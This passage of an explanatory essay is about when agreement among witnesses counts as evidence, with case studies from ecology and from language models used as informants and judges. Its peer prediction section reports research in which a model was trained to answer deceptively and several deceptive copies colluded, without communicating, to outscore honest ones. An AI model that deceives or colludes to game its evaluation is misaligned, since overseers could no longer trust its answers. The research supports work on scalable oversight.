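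Reyes-García and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different ways of measuring a person's knowledge give similar results. Besides the ecology questions, they asked people what 21 plants were used for and whether they had ever made certain objects from plants. They also visited households every week for a year to record which wild plants people had brought home. They calculated eight measures of knowledge from these data. The correlations between measures based on different sets of data were all below 0.5. A person's agreement with the group about the uses of plants was almost uncorrelated with their agreement about the ecology of plants (0.05).

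Part of the weakness probably comes from short tests and patchy records, which make two measures look less related than they are. But the result also fits the assumption that each score applies to one subject. Someone who can make a good basket may not know when the palm flowers. Reyes-García and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of data to measure a person's overall knowledge. A researcher with a particular question would do better to find out who knows about that subject.

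Consensus analysis is therefore more useful for sorting claims than for confirming them. Disagreement about the jaguarundi is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of its numbers, and a team that can run only a few surveys might survey it first. Agreement about a large animal that people see every week is fairly good evidence, because they have had many chances to see it for themselves. The competence scores do not measure how many chances people have had.

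### Language models as informants

Researchers have begun to apply the same mathematics to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, corruption and happiness. They asked ten models to answer its questions as people from a given country would, and compared the answers with those of real respondents in ten countries.

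The models had higher competence scores than people on some subjects. A high score means only that someone's answers are close to the majority's, so, as Pothugunta and Lalor point out, it does not mean that the models understood a country better than its inhabitants. A Peruvian with unusual opinions would score low but still be an authority on those opinions.

They also analysed the models and the people separately, to see whether each group had a consensus and whether the two matched. The models' shared answers matched people's on at least 80% of questions on average for corruption, but on less than half for science and technology. On both topics, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. A researcher who had looked only at the models would therefore have found a strong but mostly wrong consensus about what people think of science.

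The standard check is even less informative if one model supplies all the answers. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes panels of four characters, all played by the same model, that represent a country's population. The researchers used the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second to check that each panel was coherent. All 20 panels passed with each of two models, with typical ratios above 22 where 3 would have been enough. Any two characters gave the same answer about 95% of the time. This shows that the panels were coherent, which the researchers needed to know, but it is no evidence that people in those countries would agree with the panels' answers.

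*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) used agreement among AI models to judge the models themselves, without an answer key. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote short descriptions that had to remain true when transferred from one field to another, such as from how bacteria find food to how climbers find a summit. They then rated one another's work. For factual accuracy, a calculation closely related to consensus analysis gave more weight to the models whose ratings fitted the common pattern.

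The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.98 with their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions written by experts. The twelve models ranged from very weak to very strong, so almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the same order, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the top eight. Agreement can therefore help to identify which models know more, as it did with the students in California. But a particular statement is not necessarily true because the models agree on it, and Nordfors names shared misunderstanding as the main weakness of the approach.

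The results also varied between runs. Nordfors ran the whole game three times, and in one run the main pattern in the factual ratings was only 1.29 times as strong as the next strongest, too weak to identify the good judges. One model's score as a judge of facts was 4.68 in the first run, 3.81 in the second and 0.01 in the third.

The models also rated one another's work for beauty and intelligence. For these ratings, Nordfors refused to give more weight to models that agreed. Good judges of fact may agree because they have recognised the truth, but judges of beauty may agree because they share a convention, and rewarding them for it would treat conformity as competence. Nordfors instead gave more weight to models whose rankings stayed the same when the reference score changed. Stable rankings show that a model has a steady standard, but they don't show that the standard is good.

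Even on questions of fact, this kind of scoring penalizes anyone who disagrees with the consensus. When Nordfors created an artificial judge that copied the consensus and then reversed a fifth of its verdicts, the judge lost most of its competence score. The score would have been the same if the reversed verdicts had been correct.

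## When agreement is weak evidence

Cultural consensus analysis treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. This works when people agree because each knows the subject. But people may also agree because they talked to one another, learned from the same source, or want the same thing to be true.

### What independence means

Two witnesses are independent if, given the truth, knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Suppose two people each report whether there is a bear in a valley, and each is right 80% of the time. If they are independent, the second person is still right 80% of the time when the first is wrong. Their reports will still usually match, because both are usually right.

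In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) describe the same condition in terms of what influences a report. An independent source may misjudge the facts it reports on, but other sources' reports, and the facts those sources report on, do not influence what it says.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much independent agreement should raise our confidence. Each person in the example says there is a bear 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, so a report of a bear is four times as likely when there is a bear as when there isn't. If the odds were even beforehand, one report raises them to 4 to 1, an 80% probability that there is a bear. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

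Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a formula that also covers witnesses who are not independent. Suppose X has already said that a claim H is true. If Y agrees, the odds on H should be multiplied by

P(Y agrees | X says H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X says H, and H is false).

If Y looked for the bear himself, he is 4 times as likely to agree with X when X is right as when X is wrong. If Y repeats whatever X says, he agrees in both cases, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y repeats only 40% of what X says, as long as he is equally likely to repeat it when it is false. If Y repeats X half the time and otherwise goes to look, he agrees with probability 0.9 when X is right and 0.6 when X is wrong, a ratio of 1.5. The two reports together then give a probability of 86%, instead of the 94% they would give if Y had looked himself.

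Independent agreement is particularly strong evidence when the claim is specific. Suppose a whale has stranded in one of 20 bays. Each witness has an even chance of knowing which one, and otherwise names a bay at random. One witness's report has a 53% chance of being right. If a second, independent witness names the same bay, the probability rises to 96%, because two people who were guessing would rarely pick the same one. With only two bays, a single report would be more credible, at 75%, but a second matching report would raise that only to 90%, because guessers would often agree. *Testimony* (2003) discusses this effect under the name "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

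McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness who reports something improbable may also lose credibility, which agreement from another independent witness can restore. People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) report experiments in which participants trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely, and more as other sources agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had a shared background, such as attending the same bad school. The researchers told participants about this background, but outside an experiment someone would have to discover it.

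### Copying

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because they share his opinions, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers. A witness can therefore be highly reliable and still add no evidence. Likewise, people who pass on a rumour uncritically add no evidence for it.

*When experts disagree* (2006) objects to this argument on the grounds that the principle behind it is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A large following can be evidence of skill. If twenty people copy one hunter because he keeps coming home with meat, he is probably a good hunter, and a researcher looking for experts should want to know about the twenty. But if they all repeat his statement that the caribou have crossed the river, there is still only one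 observation of the crossing.

The philosopher Barnett suggests asking whether the agreement was predictable. If anyone could have been certain beforehand that a group would agree, their shared opinion provides only as much evidence as one member's opinion would, however large the group. This test is useful because it does not require knowing exactly how the members influenced one another.

People who have heard each other's opinions can still provide some corroboration. Goldman points out that one person might listen to another's reasons, think of objections the other had not considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. This gives the listener a chance to catch the other's mistakes. The walrus hunters who reviewed the preliminary maps in Nunavik could corroborate them this way if they compared each marked area with their own memories, but not if they simply deferred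 to whoever had marked it.

In consensus analysis, copying can do more harm than wasting a few interviews, because the method uses agreement to decide whom to believe. In the earlier example, three people answered 50 questions. A matched B on 82% of them and C on 74%, while B and C matched on 68%, which gave A, B and C competence scores of about 0.92, 0.69 and 0.52.

Now suppose that B and C discuss the questions beforehand. Sometimes B adopts C's answer and sometimes C adopts B's, so that each is right as often as before and matches A as often as before. But B and C now match each other on 42 questions instead of 34, a rate of 0.84. The products of the scores become

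*ab* = 0.64, *ac* = 0.48 and *bc* = 0.68,

so *a*² = 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.68 = 0.452. A's score falls to about 0.67, while B's rises to 0.95 and C's to 0.71. A still knows the most but now appears to know the least.

These scores would badly mislead someone about the otters. When A said there were otters in the river and B and C said there were not, the original scores gave a 59% chance of otters, while the new scores give 2%. Someone who knew how often each person was right, and how often B and C were wrong together, would put the chance at about 80%. B and C were both wrong on about 4% of questions before their discussion and are both wrong on about 12% now, so their joint denial should count for less than it did, but the method gives it much more weight.

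The result would not look suspicious, because three scores can fit three match rates exactly. In a group of ten, two people who copied each other would match more often than their scores predicted, and a researcher might notice. But if all ten had learned their answers from the same elder, a single pattern would explain their agreement very well, and the group would pass the standard check more easily than ten people who had each made their own observations.

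### A common source

Bovens and Hartmann describe a murder case in which one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three reports fit together and seem to make a strong case against the butler. But if all three witnesses saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it, the reports fit together because they all come from one observation, even though no witness copied another.

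The same problem limits an argument for trusting majorities, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that each person has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that people are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101.

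Secret voting stops people from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent. The voters may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same mistaken method or worked in the same distracting heat. Any of these can make them all more likely to be wrong at once.

Suppose the available evidence points the right way on nine questions out of ten, giving each person an 80% chance of being right, and misleads on the tenth, where each person has only a 20% chance. Overall, each person is right 74% of the time. A majority of 11 people is right 89% of the time, and a majority of a million only 90%, because the larger group is still wrong whenever the evidence misleads. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 74% average would wrongly suggest that a large enough group is almost never wrong. The size of the majority doesn't show when the evidence is misleading, because about 80%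 of the million would agree either way.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that juries are usually in this position. Jurors share the evidence presented in court, and the defendant's actual guilt or innocence affects their votes only through that evidence. Adding jurors can therefore give a better idea of what the evidence suggests, but it cannot correct misleading evidence.

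A majority can also be wrong because superficial information is common and better information is rare. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people know that Philadelphia is a big city in the state, but fewer know that the capital is Harrisburg.

Their remedy is to also ask people how they think others will answer. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 85% to agree with them. The other 35% say no but realise that most people will get it wrong, and expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 80% yes and 20% no. Since 35% said no, more than the 20% predicted, a simple version of the method selects "no" even though most people said yes. McCoy and Prelec turned this principle into a statistical model, which performed well against several others, including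 a version of consensus analysis, on data from seven studies.

The method works only if someone in the group knows more than the others. If everyone in a village hunts by day, asking them to predict one another's answers will not reveal how common a nocturnal animal is.

### A common interest

Witnesses who have never met can also make the same mistake because it suits them all, as hunters might if they hoped that missing seabirds had moved rather than died. They need not be lying, since hope can affect what people notice and remember.

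Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the difference may be that companies chose to study more promising drugs. But a reader who suspects bias should be cautious about counting ten favourable company studies as ten separate pieces of evidence, since the same interest may have influenced all of them. An unfavourable result from a company would be more persuasive, because it goes against the company's interest.

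An interest that affects a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funding may habitually exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings. Someone who asks several of them for a second opinion will find that they agree, and may not know anyone else qualified to judge. It helps to find a witness with the opposite interest. If the Cowichan and the Musqueam both said that a village was Cowichan, the Musqueam testimony would be especially valuable, because the Musqueam oppose the Cowichan claim to the land.

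### The effective number of witnesses

If researchers know how strongly witnesses' errors are correlated, they can estimate how many independent witnesses the group is worth. Suppose *k* people estimate the size of a herd. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is φ. The variance of their average estimate is

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*.

The average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

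*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

This is the effective number of witnesses. If φ is 0, it equals *k*, and if φ is 1, it is 1 however many people there are. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces it in a large group. When φ is 0.1, ten people count as about five independent witnesses and a hundred count as about nine. The effective number can never exceed 1/φ, which here is ten.

For questions with right and wrong answers, φ is the correlation between two people's errors, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. Suppose two people answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four questions, and φ would be 0. If they are both wrong on 12, φ is 0.5.

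Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula to measure how much evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Developers often use one language model to mark the work of another, and some use several models from different companies, hoping these will make different mistakes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

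The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one pair on average. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

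Unanimous agreement was also less reliable than it looked. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. A developer who accepted every unanimous verdict without checking it would have accepted 29 wrong answers.

Choosing models from different companies did little to help. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.389, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering slightly reduced the effective number of judges, from 2.18 to 1.94. Adding more judges would not have helped much either, because five already gave an effective number of 1.96, and at this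 level of correlation even an unlimited panel could not exceed about 2.6.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. One, a 1979 method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without an answer key, much as consensus analysis does. It was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority, but did a little better than a majority on another test, in which the models chose between two explanations. Across four sets of questions, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

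Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human figures are less certain because Kohli drew ten labels for each question at random from the pool of a hundred, rather than following the same people across questions. The comparison also favours people because a mistake made by most of them was counted as the correct answer.

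Some questions are also harder than others, so even people who have never influenced one another tend to make errors on the same ones. But difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation here. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

The nine models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

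Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models could exceed the random rate because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the tests would probably share mistakes too. But one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

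Shared errors matter particularly when one model marks another. If both would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot give credit for the right answer.

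Researchers can calculate φ only if they know which answers were wrong. For a claim that nobody can test, they would have to measure the correlation on other questions and assume it is similar for that claim. The assumption could fail if all the witnesses have a reason to mislead on the untestable claim but not on the other questions.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction encourages witnesses to be honest when nobody can check their answers. It scores an answer by how well it helps predict what other people or models will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

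Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, then estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. The expert does this twice, before and after seeing a different participant's answer. If *s* is the participant that supplies the extra information and *t* is the one whose answer the expert predicts, then *s* scores

log P(*t*'s answer | *s*'s answer) − log P(*t*'s answer).

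For example, if the expert gave *t*'s answer a 20% chance and raises this to 60% after reading what *s* wrote, *s* scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the expert lowers it to 10%, *s* scores about −0.7. Each participant plays both roles with the others, and the scores are added up. The expert is scored separately, and its average score is highest when it reports its real probabilities.

This differs from rewarding agreement. If everyone was going to give the same answer anyway, the expert could predict it, and a participant who gave it would score almost nothing. A participant who explains a difficult problem well can score highly even when *t* gets it wrong, because the explanation may help the expert see where *t* is likely to make mistakes.

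Qiu and colleagues proved two theorems about when people have an incentive to be honest. The first assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning no one can expect to gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

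The second theorem allows participants and experts to start with different beliefs, as models trained on different data probably would, provided that the differences are limited and the beliefs are independent draws from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a participant can gain only a little by being dishonest. The theorem applies to a slightly different version of the scoring, which combines the experts' predictions before taking logarithms.

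Both theorems are about whether participants report their beliefs honestly, not whether those beliefs are true. If all the participants have learned the same falsehood, they can honestly report it, and peer prediction gives none of them a reason to doubt it. The method could help with witnesses who have an interest in misleading people, but it cannot supply information that the participants lack.

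Qiu and colleagues ran experiments with more than 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the researchers never used the correct answers in training. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

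Peer prediction was best at detecting deception when the participants were much larger than the expert. It still worked when they were more than a hundred times larger, while AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on testimony, so honest testimony helps a great deal and deceptive testimony does obvious harm, whereas testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can often work out the answer alone.

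This also means that a better expert can make the results worse. The correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The results also varied by subject. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in different areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

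Collusion remains the main unsolved problem. The theorems show that a participant cannot expect to gain much by deceiving alone, but they do not cover several participants who deceive together. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

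The deceptive copies could achieve this without communicating. They had the same training and the same instruction to deceive, so each one's answer helped the expert predict the others' lies.

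## Comparing traditional knowledge with surveys, and who may judge it

Comparing witnesses' answers with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all share, but comparing them with a different kind of evidence, such as a survey, sometimes can. Surveys also have errors, so a survey that contradicts a hunter does not necessarily prove the hunter wrong. Some people object to the whole procedure because scientists decide how hunters' knowledge is tested.

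### Focus groups and transects in Nicaragua

*Testing focus groups as a tool for connecting indigenous and local knowledge…* (Danielsen and colleagues, 2014) compared villagers' and scientists' records of the abundance of wild plants and animals in Nicaragua. Both groups walked transects, fixed routes along which an observer counts species. Villagers also rated the abundance of each species in focus groups.

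The villagers' and scientists' transect counts had a correlation of 0.78, so the villagers surveyed the forest much as the scientists did. The focus groups' ratings matched the counts far less well, with correlations of 0.43 for birds, 0.30 for plants and 0.06 for mammals, and the ratings reliably identified only the species that people described as "many". The abstract describes the data as comparable, which is fair for the two sets of counts but not for the mammal ratings, which barely predicted the counts.

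Only the focus groups relied on what villagers already knew. A villager who counts birds along a transect is doing a survey, and someone who moved to the village last year might do it just as well.

Errors in the counts can explain part of the focus groups' poor results. Suppose the villagers' and scientists' counts had independent errors of about the same size. Each set of counts would then have a correlation of √0.78, or about 0.88, with the real numbers of plants and animals. Even a focus group that knew those numbers exactly could not have done better than that, but 0.88 is still twice what the groups achieved for birds.

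The result for mammals is harder to interpret because hunted animals tend to hide from anyone walking through the forest, so the mammal counts may have been much less reliable than the others. A correlation of 0.06 shows that the focus groups and the counts disagreed about mammals, but not which of them was wrong.

The focus groups cost about an eighth as much as transects, which matters to a government that cannot pay for transects everywhere. However, holding eight focus groups instead of one would not help much if people in all of them made the same mistakes. It would probably be better to use focus groups to identify the plentiful species and spend the savings on transects for the rest.

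### Camera traps in Brazil

Prado, Murrieta and colleagues (2014), in *Local and scientific knowledge for assessing the use of fallows*, asked where animals spend their time. They worked in three communities in south-eastern Brazil whose founders included escaped and freed slaves. For about 200 years, people there have cleared small fields in the forest, farmed them briefly and then let the trees grow back. Old fields at different stages of regrowth now lie next to mature forest that nobody has farmed.

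The researchers interviewed 36 men over 40, nearly all the men of that age in the three communities. They asked whether each animal appeared more often in the mature forest, more often in the patchwork, or equally in both. They also ran camera traps in both places for almost the same total time and obtained 981 records of animals, enough to analyse five species. On average, 38% of the men's answers matched the camera results. Guessing at random among the three answers would have matched about 33% of the time.

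The camera results were an imperfect test of the men's answers, however. For four of the five species, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two habitats, so they treated "equally in both" as the correct answer. One of the four was the armadillo, which the cameras recorded 20 times in the patchwork and only seven times in the mature forest. Most of the men (56%) said that armadillos preferred the patchwork, and none said that they preferred the mature forest. Those men may well have been right, because 27 records are too few to rule out a real preference. Even if we count their answer as correct, average agreement rises only to 40%.

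The men did worst on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. The cameras recorded it about twice as often in the mature forest, but only 27% of the men said it preferred that forest.

To judge where an animal spends its time, a person has to compare how often he sees it in two places and allow for the time he has spent in each. These men had mostly farmed, gardened and kept livestock in the patchwork, so they would have met more animals there even if the animals used both habitats equally. The walrus hunters of Nunavik had the same difficulty with animals that seemed to stay near the coast. The men's greater time in the patchwork may be why they placed three of the five species that Prado and colleagues compared, the opossum, the armadillo and the deer, there more often than in the mature forest. They placed only the tayra, a large relative of the weasel, more often in the mature forest, and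 were evenly split on the coati.

The men did much better when the researchers asked whether animals were active by day or by night. Every man said the opossum and the paca, a large rodent, were nocturnal, and the cameras took at least 99% of the pictures of each at night. More than 80% of the men were right about the armadillo, the deer, the raccoon and the coati. This question is easier because a few encounters can answer it, wherever they happen. The men were less sure about the tayra and the agouti, another rodent. The cameras took over 90% of the pictures of each in daylight, but fewer than half of the men said they were active by day.

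The men also did not agree most about the most common animals. The tayra was the second most photographed species, yet the men, who said they rarely met one, disagreed about its habitat more than about almost any other animal's. By contrast, 97% said that tapirs preferred the mature forest, although the cameras recorded only five tapirs, three in the mature forest and two in the patchwork. Prado and colleagues suspect the men meant that tapirs had almost disappeared from the area and taken refuge in nearby reserves, and a survey in a neighbouring park did find many more. If they are right, the men agreed because they all knew the tapirs had gone, rather than because they had seen which habitat tapirs used.

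### What hake eat

Fishers in St. Georges Bay, Nova Scotia, worried that white hake were eating young lobsters that the fishers would later depend on. They said they often found small lobsters in hake stomachs. Biologists who had examined hake stomachs disagreed, but the fishers replied that the biologists had sampled the wrong places at the wrong time of year.

Ruddle and Davis (2011), in *What is "Ecological" in Local Ecological Knowledge?*, describe how fishers, biologists and social scientists tested this together. The team asked experts recommended by other fishers where and when to look for hake that had eaten lobster. The experts were almost unanimous, and the team chose three sites that at least three of them had named independently. Other fishers suggested three more sites in deeper water.

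The team caught 3,093 hake in 2001 and 2002 and found no lobster in their stomachs. By the same arithmetic that applies to software failures, probably no more than about one hake in a thousand had lobster in its stomach.

The fishers probably did not invent what they saw. Four of the hake had eaten a kind of shrimp that resembles a small lobster, especially when partly digested, and none of the fishers at a later meeting had heard of it. Some fishers had probably seen real lobsters too, because an earlier study had found one in about every thousand hake caught in autumn. Someone who guts thousands of hake a day could therefore see a lobster every day and reasonably call this common, even though very few hake eat them. Ruddle and Davis add that people remember more clearly what could affect their livelihood, so fishers would have remembered a lobster better than the other stomach contents.

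The fishers also missed a lobster predator they handled regularly. The team found young lobsters in 13 of the 73 shorthorn sculpins it examined. Sculpins are spiny and have no market value, so fishers throw them back or use them as bait and have no reason to open them. More interviews would only have produced more reports about hake, because none of the fishers had looked inside a sculpin.

### Counting whales from the ice

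In Alaska, the official count was wrong. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling worldwide, banned Inupiat and Yupik people from hunting bowhead whales because scientists believed that few were left. Whaling captains responded that September by forming the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission. They added a scientific committee in 1980 to set their own research priorities instead of relying on government scientists, according to NiCHE's *Bowhead Whaling Bans, Environmental Activism, and Adaptation Among Iñupiat Peoples in Alaska* (2025).

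The dispute was partly about what an observer on the ice can see. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* (Krogman, Rugh and colleagues, 1989) describes how observers counted whales from the seaward edge of the ice attached to the shore. An observer there can see whales up to about four kilometres away. The whalers said that many whales passed farther out or travelled under the ice.

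Scientists checked this with underwater microphones. A whale's call reaches the nearest microphone first, and scientists can work out the whale's position from the delays before it reaches the others, as the North Slope Borough explains in *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census*. Sound travels about 1.4 kilometres a second in cold seawater, so if a call reaches one microphone half a second before another, the whale is about 700 metres closer to the first. The recordings confirmed that whales were passing out of the observers' sight, and scientists used them to correct the counts.

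Estimates that combined sightings with recorded calls put the population at about 6,000 in 1985 and 7,700 in 1986. Identifying individual whales in aerial photographs gave estimates between about 4,700 and 7,000 for the same period, depending on the statistical model. This method does not require seeing or hearing every whale that passes Point Barrow, so it is useful support for the higher numbers.

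The whalers had an interest in a high estimate, which gave the regulators a reason to discount their testimony. But the whalers also explained which whales the scientists were missing and why, so the scientists could look for those whales with instruments and not have to rely on the whalers' word. The whalers may not have been able to supply the total themselves, because a captain may know that whales travel under the ice without knowing whether there are 3,000 of them or 8,000.

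The North Slope Borough, the local government, was still running the bowhead census in 2019, and the results help set the hunters' quota, according to Alaska Public Media's *To get count on bowhead whales, North Slope scientists head out* (2019). Scientists also consult whaling captains about where to put the observation post, according to the borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*. The borough says that keeping the quota is one of its main goals, so evidence that someone else can check, such as recordings and photographs, remains useful.

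### How often is local knowledge right?

No recent meta-analysis seems to combine these comparisons, and individual results vary widely. Prado and colleagues mention a study in French Guiana in which about 70% of what Wayãpi people reported about tapirs' diet agreed with scientific records. *Integrating Traditional and Evolutionary Knowledge in Biodiversity Conservation* (Fraser, Coon and colleagues, 2006) compared Cree knowledge of brook charr, a relative of salmon, at Mistassini Lake in Quebec with genetic and survey data. The two mostly agreed about where different populations bred and how they migrated. The Cree knew more about particular rivers and could describe changes over 40 years, whereas the scientists had collected data for only four.

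Averaging the published results would not show how often local knowledge is right in general, because researchers do not choose what they study at random. According to Prado and colleagues, comparisons of where animals live and how common they are have mostly covered fish and birds. The only land mammals in earlier comparisons were the caribou and the arctic fox. Researchers tend to ask about animals that local people hunt, trap or see often, and people probably know more about those animals than about others.

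Some collections of cases are even less representative. Tengö and colleagues chose seven studies that combined local and scientific knowledge to show how the two can complement each other, so their list can't be used to estimate how often the two conflict. In one of the studies, from British Columbia, fishers and scientists never contradicted each other about the behaviour of fish.

Researchers may also avoid testing local knowledge at all. In *Constructing confidence*, Davis and Ruddle (2010) examined 15 of the most cited articles on local and traditional ecological knowledge. They judged that only three, one of which Davis had co-written, treated such knowledge as needing much more than confirmation. Several of the 15, including the two most cited, were overviews, which might not be expected to report new tests. But Davis and Ruddle complain that these overviews rarely discussed the methods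 of the research they cited.

This is not direct evidence that journals or authors suppress unfavourable results. A sympathetic researcher might be reluctant to publish a comparison that embarrassed a community, but a striking failure, such as the one about hake, makes an interesting article. These two biases could partly cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

### The argument over testing

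In 2005, Gilchrist, Mallory and Merkel compared local knowledge of four seabird species with scientific studies, starting an argument about whether scientists should make such comparisons. Gilchrist and Mallory wanted managers to check local knowledge scientifically before relying on it, because a mistake about a declining population could let a hunt continue until few birds were left. They defended this position in *Comparing Expert-Based Science With Local Ecological Knowledge: What Are We Afraid Of?* (2007).

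Brook and McLachlan replied to the original article in 2005. They welcomed its interest in local knowledge but objected that it tested the reliability of that knowledge against scientific studies without discussing the studies' weaknesses. They pointed out that officials in the Canadian Arctic had dismissed what local people said about bowhead whales and caribou until local knowledge was used to correct biases in the surveys. They also argued that research on local knowledge should aim to empower the communities that hold it.

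The first objection is a good one, but it is a reason to test surveys as well as hunters, not to stop testing. If a hunter and a survey disagree, a researcher should ask how each could have gone wrong. In Alaska that question would have led to the whales beyond the observers' sight, and in Nova Scotia it led to the shrimp.

Davis and Ruddle read Brook and McLachlan as saying that testing is fundamentally disrespectful, and rejected this as irrational. In their view, researchers show respect by being honest about their work and the limits of their findings. They also think refusing to test local knowledge hurts the people who hold it. Governments mostly rely on science when they manage wildlife, and an official who wants to ignore a community can easily dismiss untested claims as anecdotes.

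Davis and Ruddle's best example comes from New Zealand, where Māori were trying to recover their traditional fishing rights. Researchers checked Māori knowledge of fish and fishing grounds against fisheries biology and the records of early European voyages. The results were accepted as legal evidence and helped Māori regain rights that had been taken from them. Davis and Ruddle also warn that powerful people within a community can misuse a rule against questioning its traditions. They quote the marine biologist R. E. Johannes, who described Pacific island politicians destroying natural resources and telling critics that outsiders did not understand their culture.

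Testing can also hurt people, as another of Davis and Ruddle's examples shows. In 1999 the anthropologist Shepard Krech published *The Ecological Indian*, which asked whether Native North Americans had really been conservationists. To Krech's surprise, opponents of Native American rights used the book as proof that Indigenous people had been greedy and irresponsible. Davis and Ruddle defend his right to ask the question, and they are right that an unwelcome answer may still be true. But a community that has seen research used this way has good reason to ask what will happen to the results before it agrees to take part.

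The dispute continued for years. In *A plea for empowerment through rational scepticism* (2013), Davis and Ruddle were still answering Brook's accusation that they had set local knowledge and science against each other.

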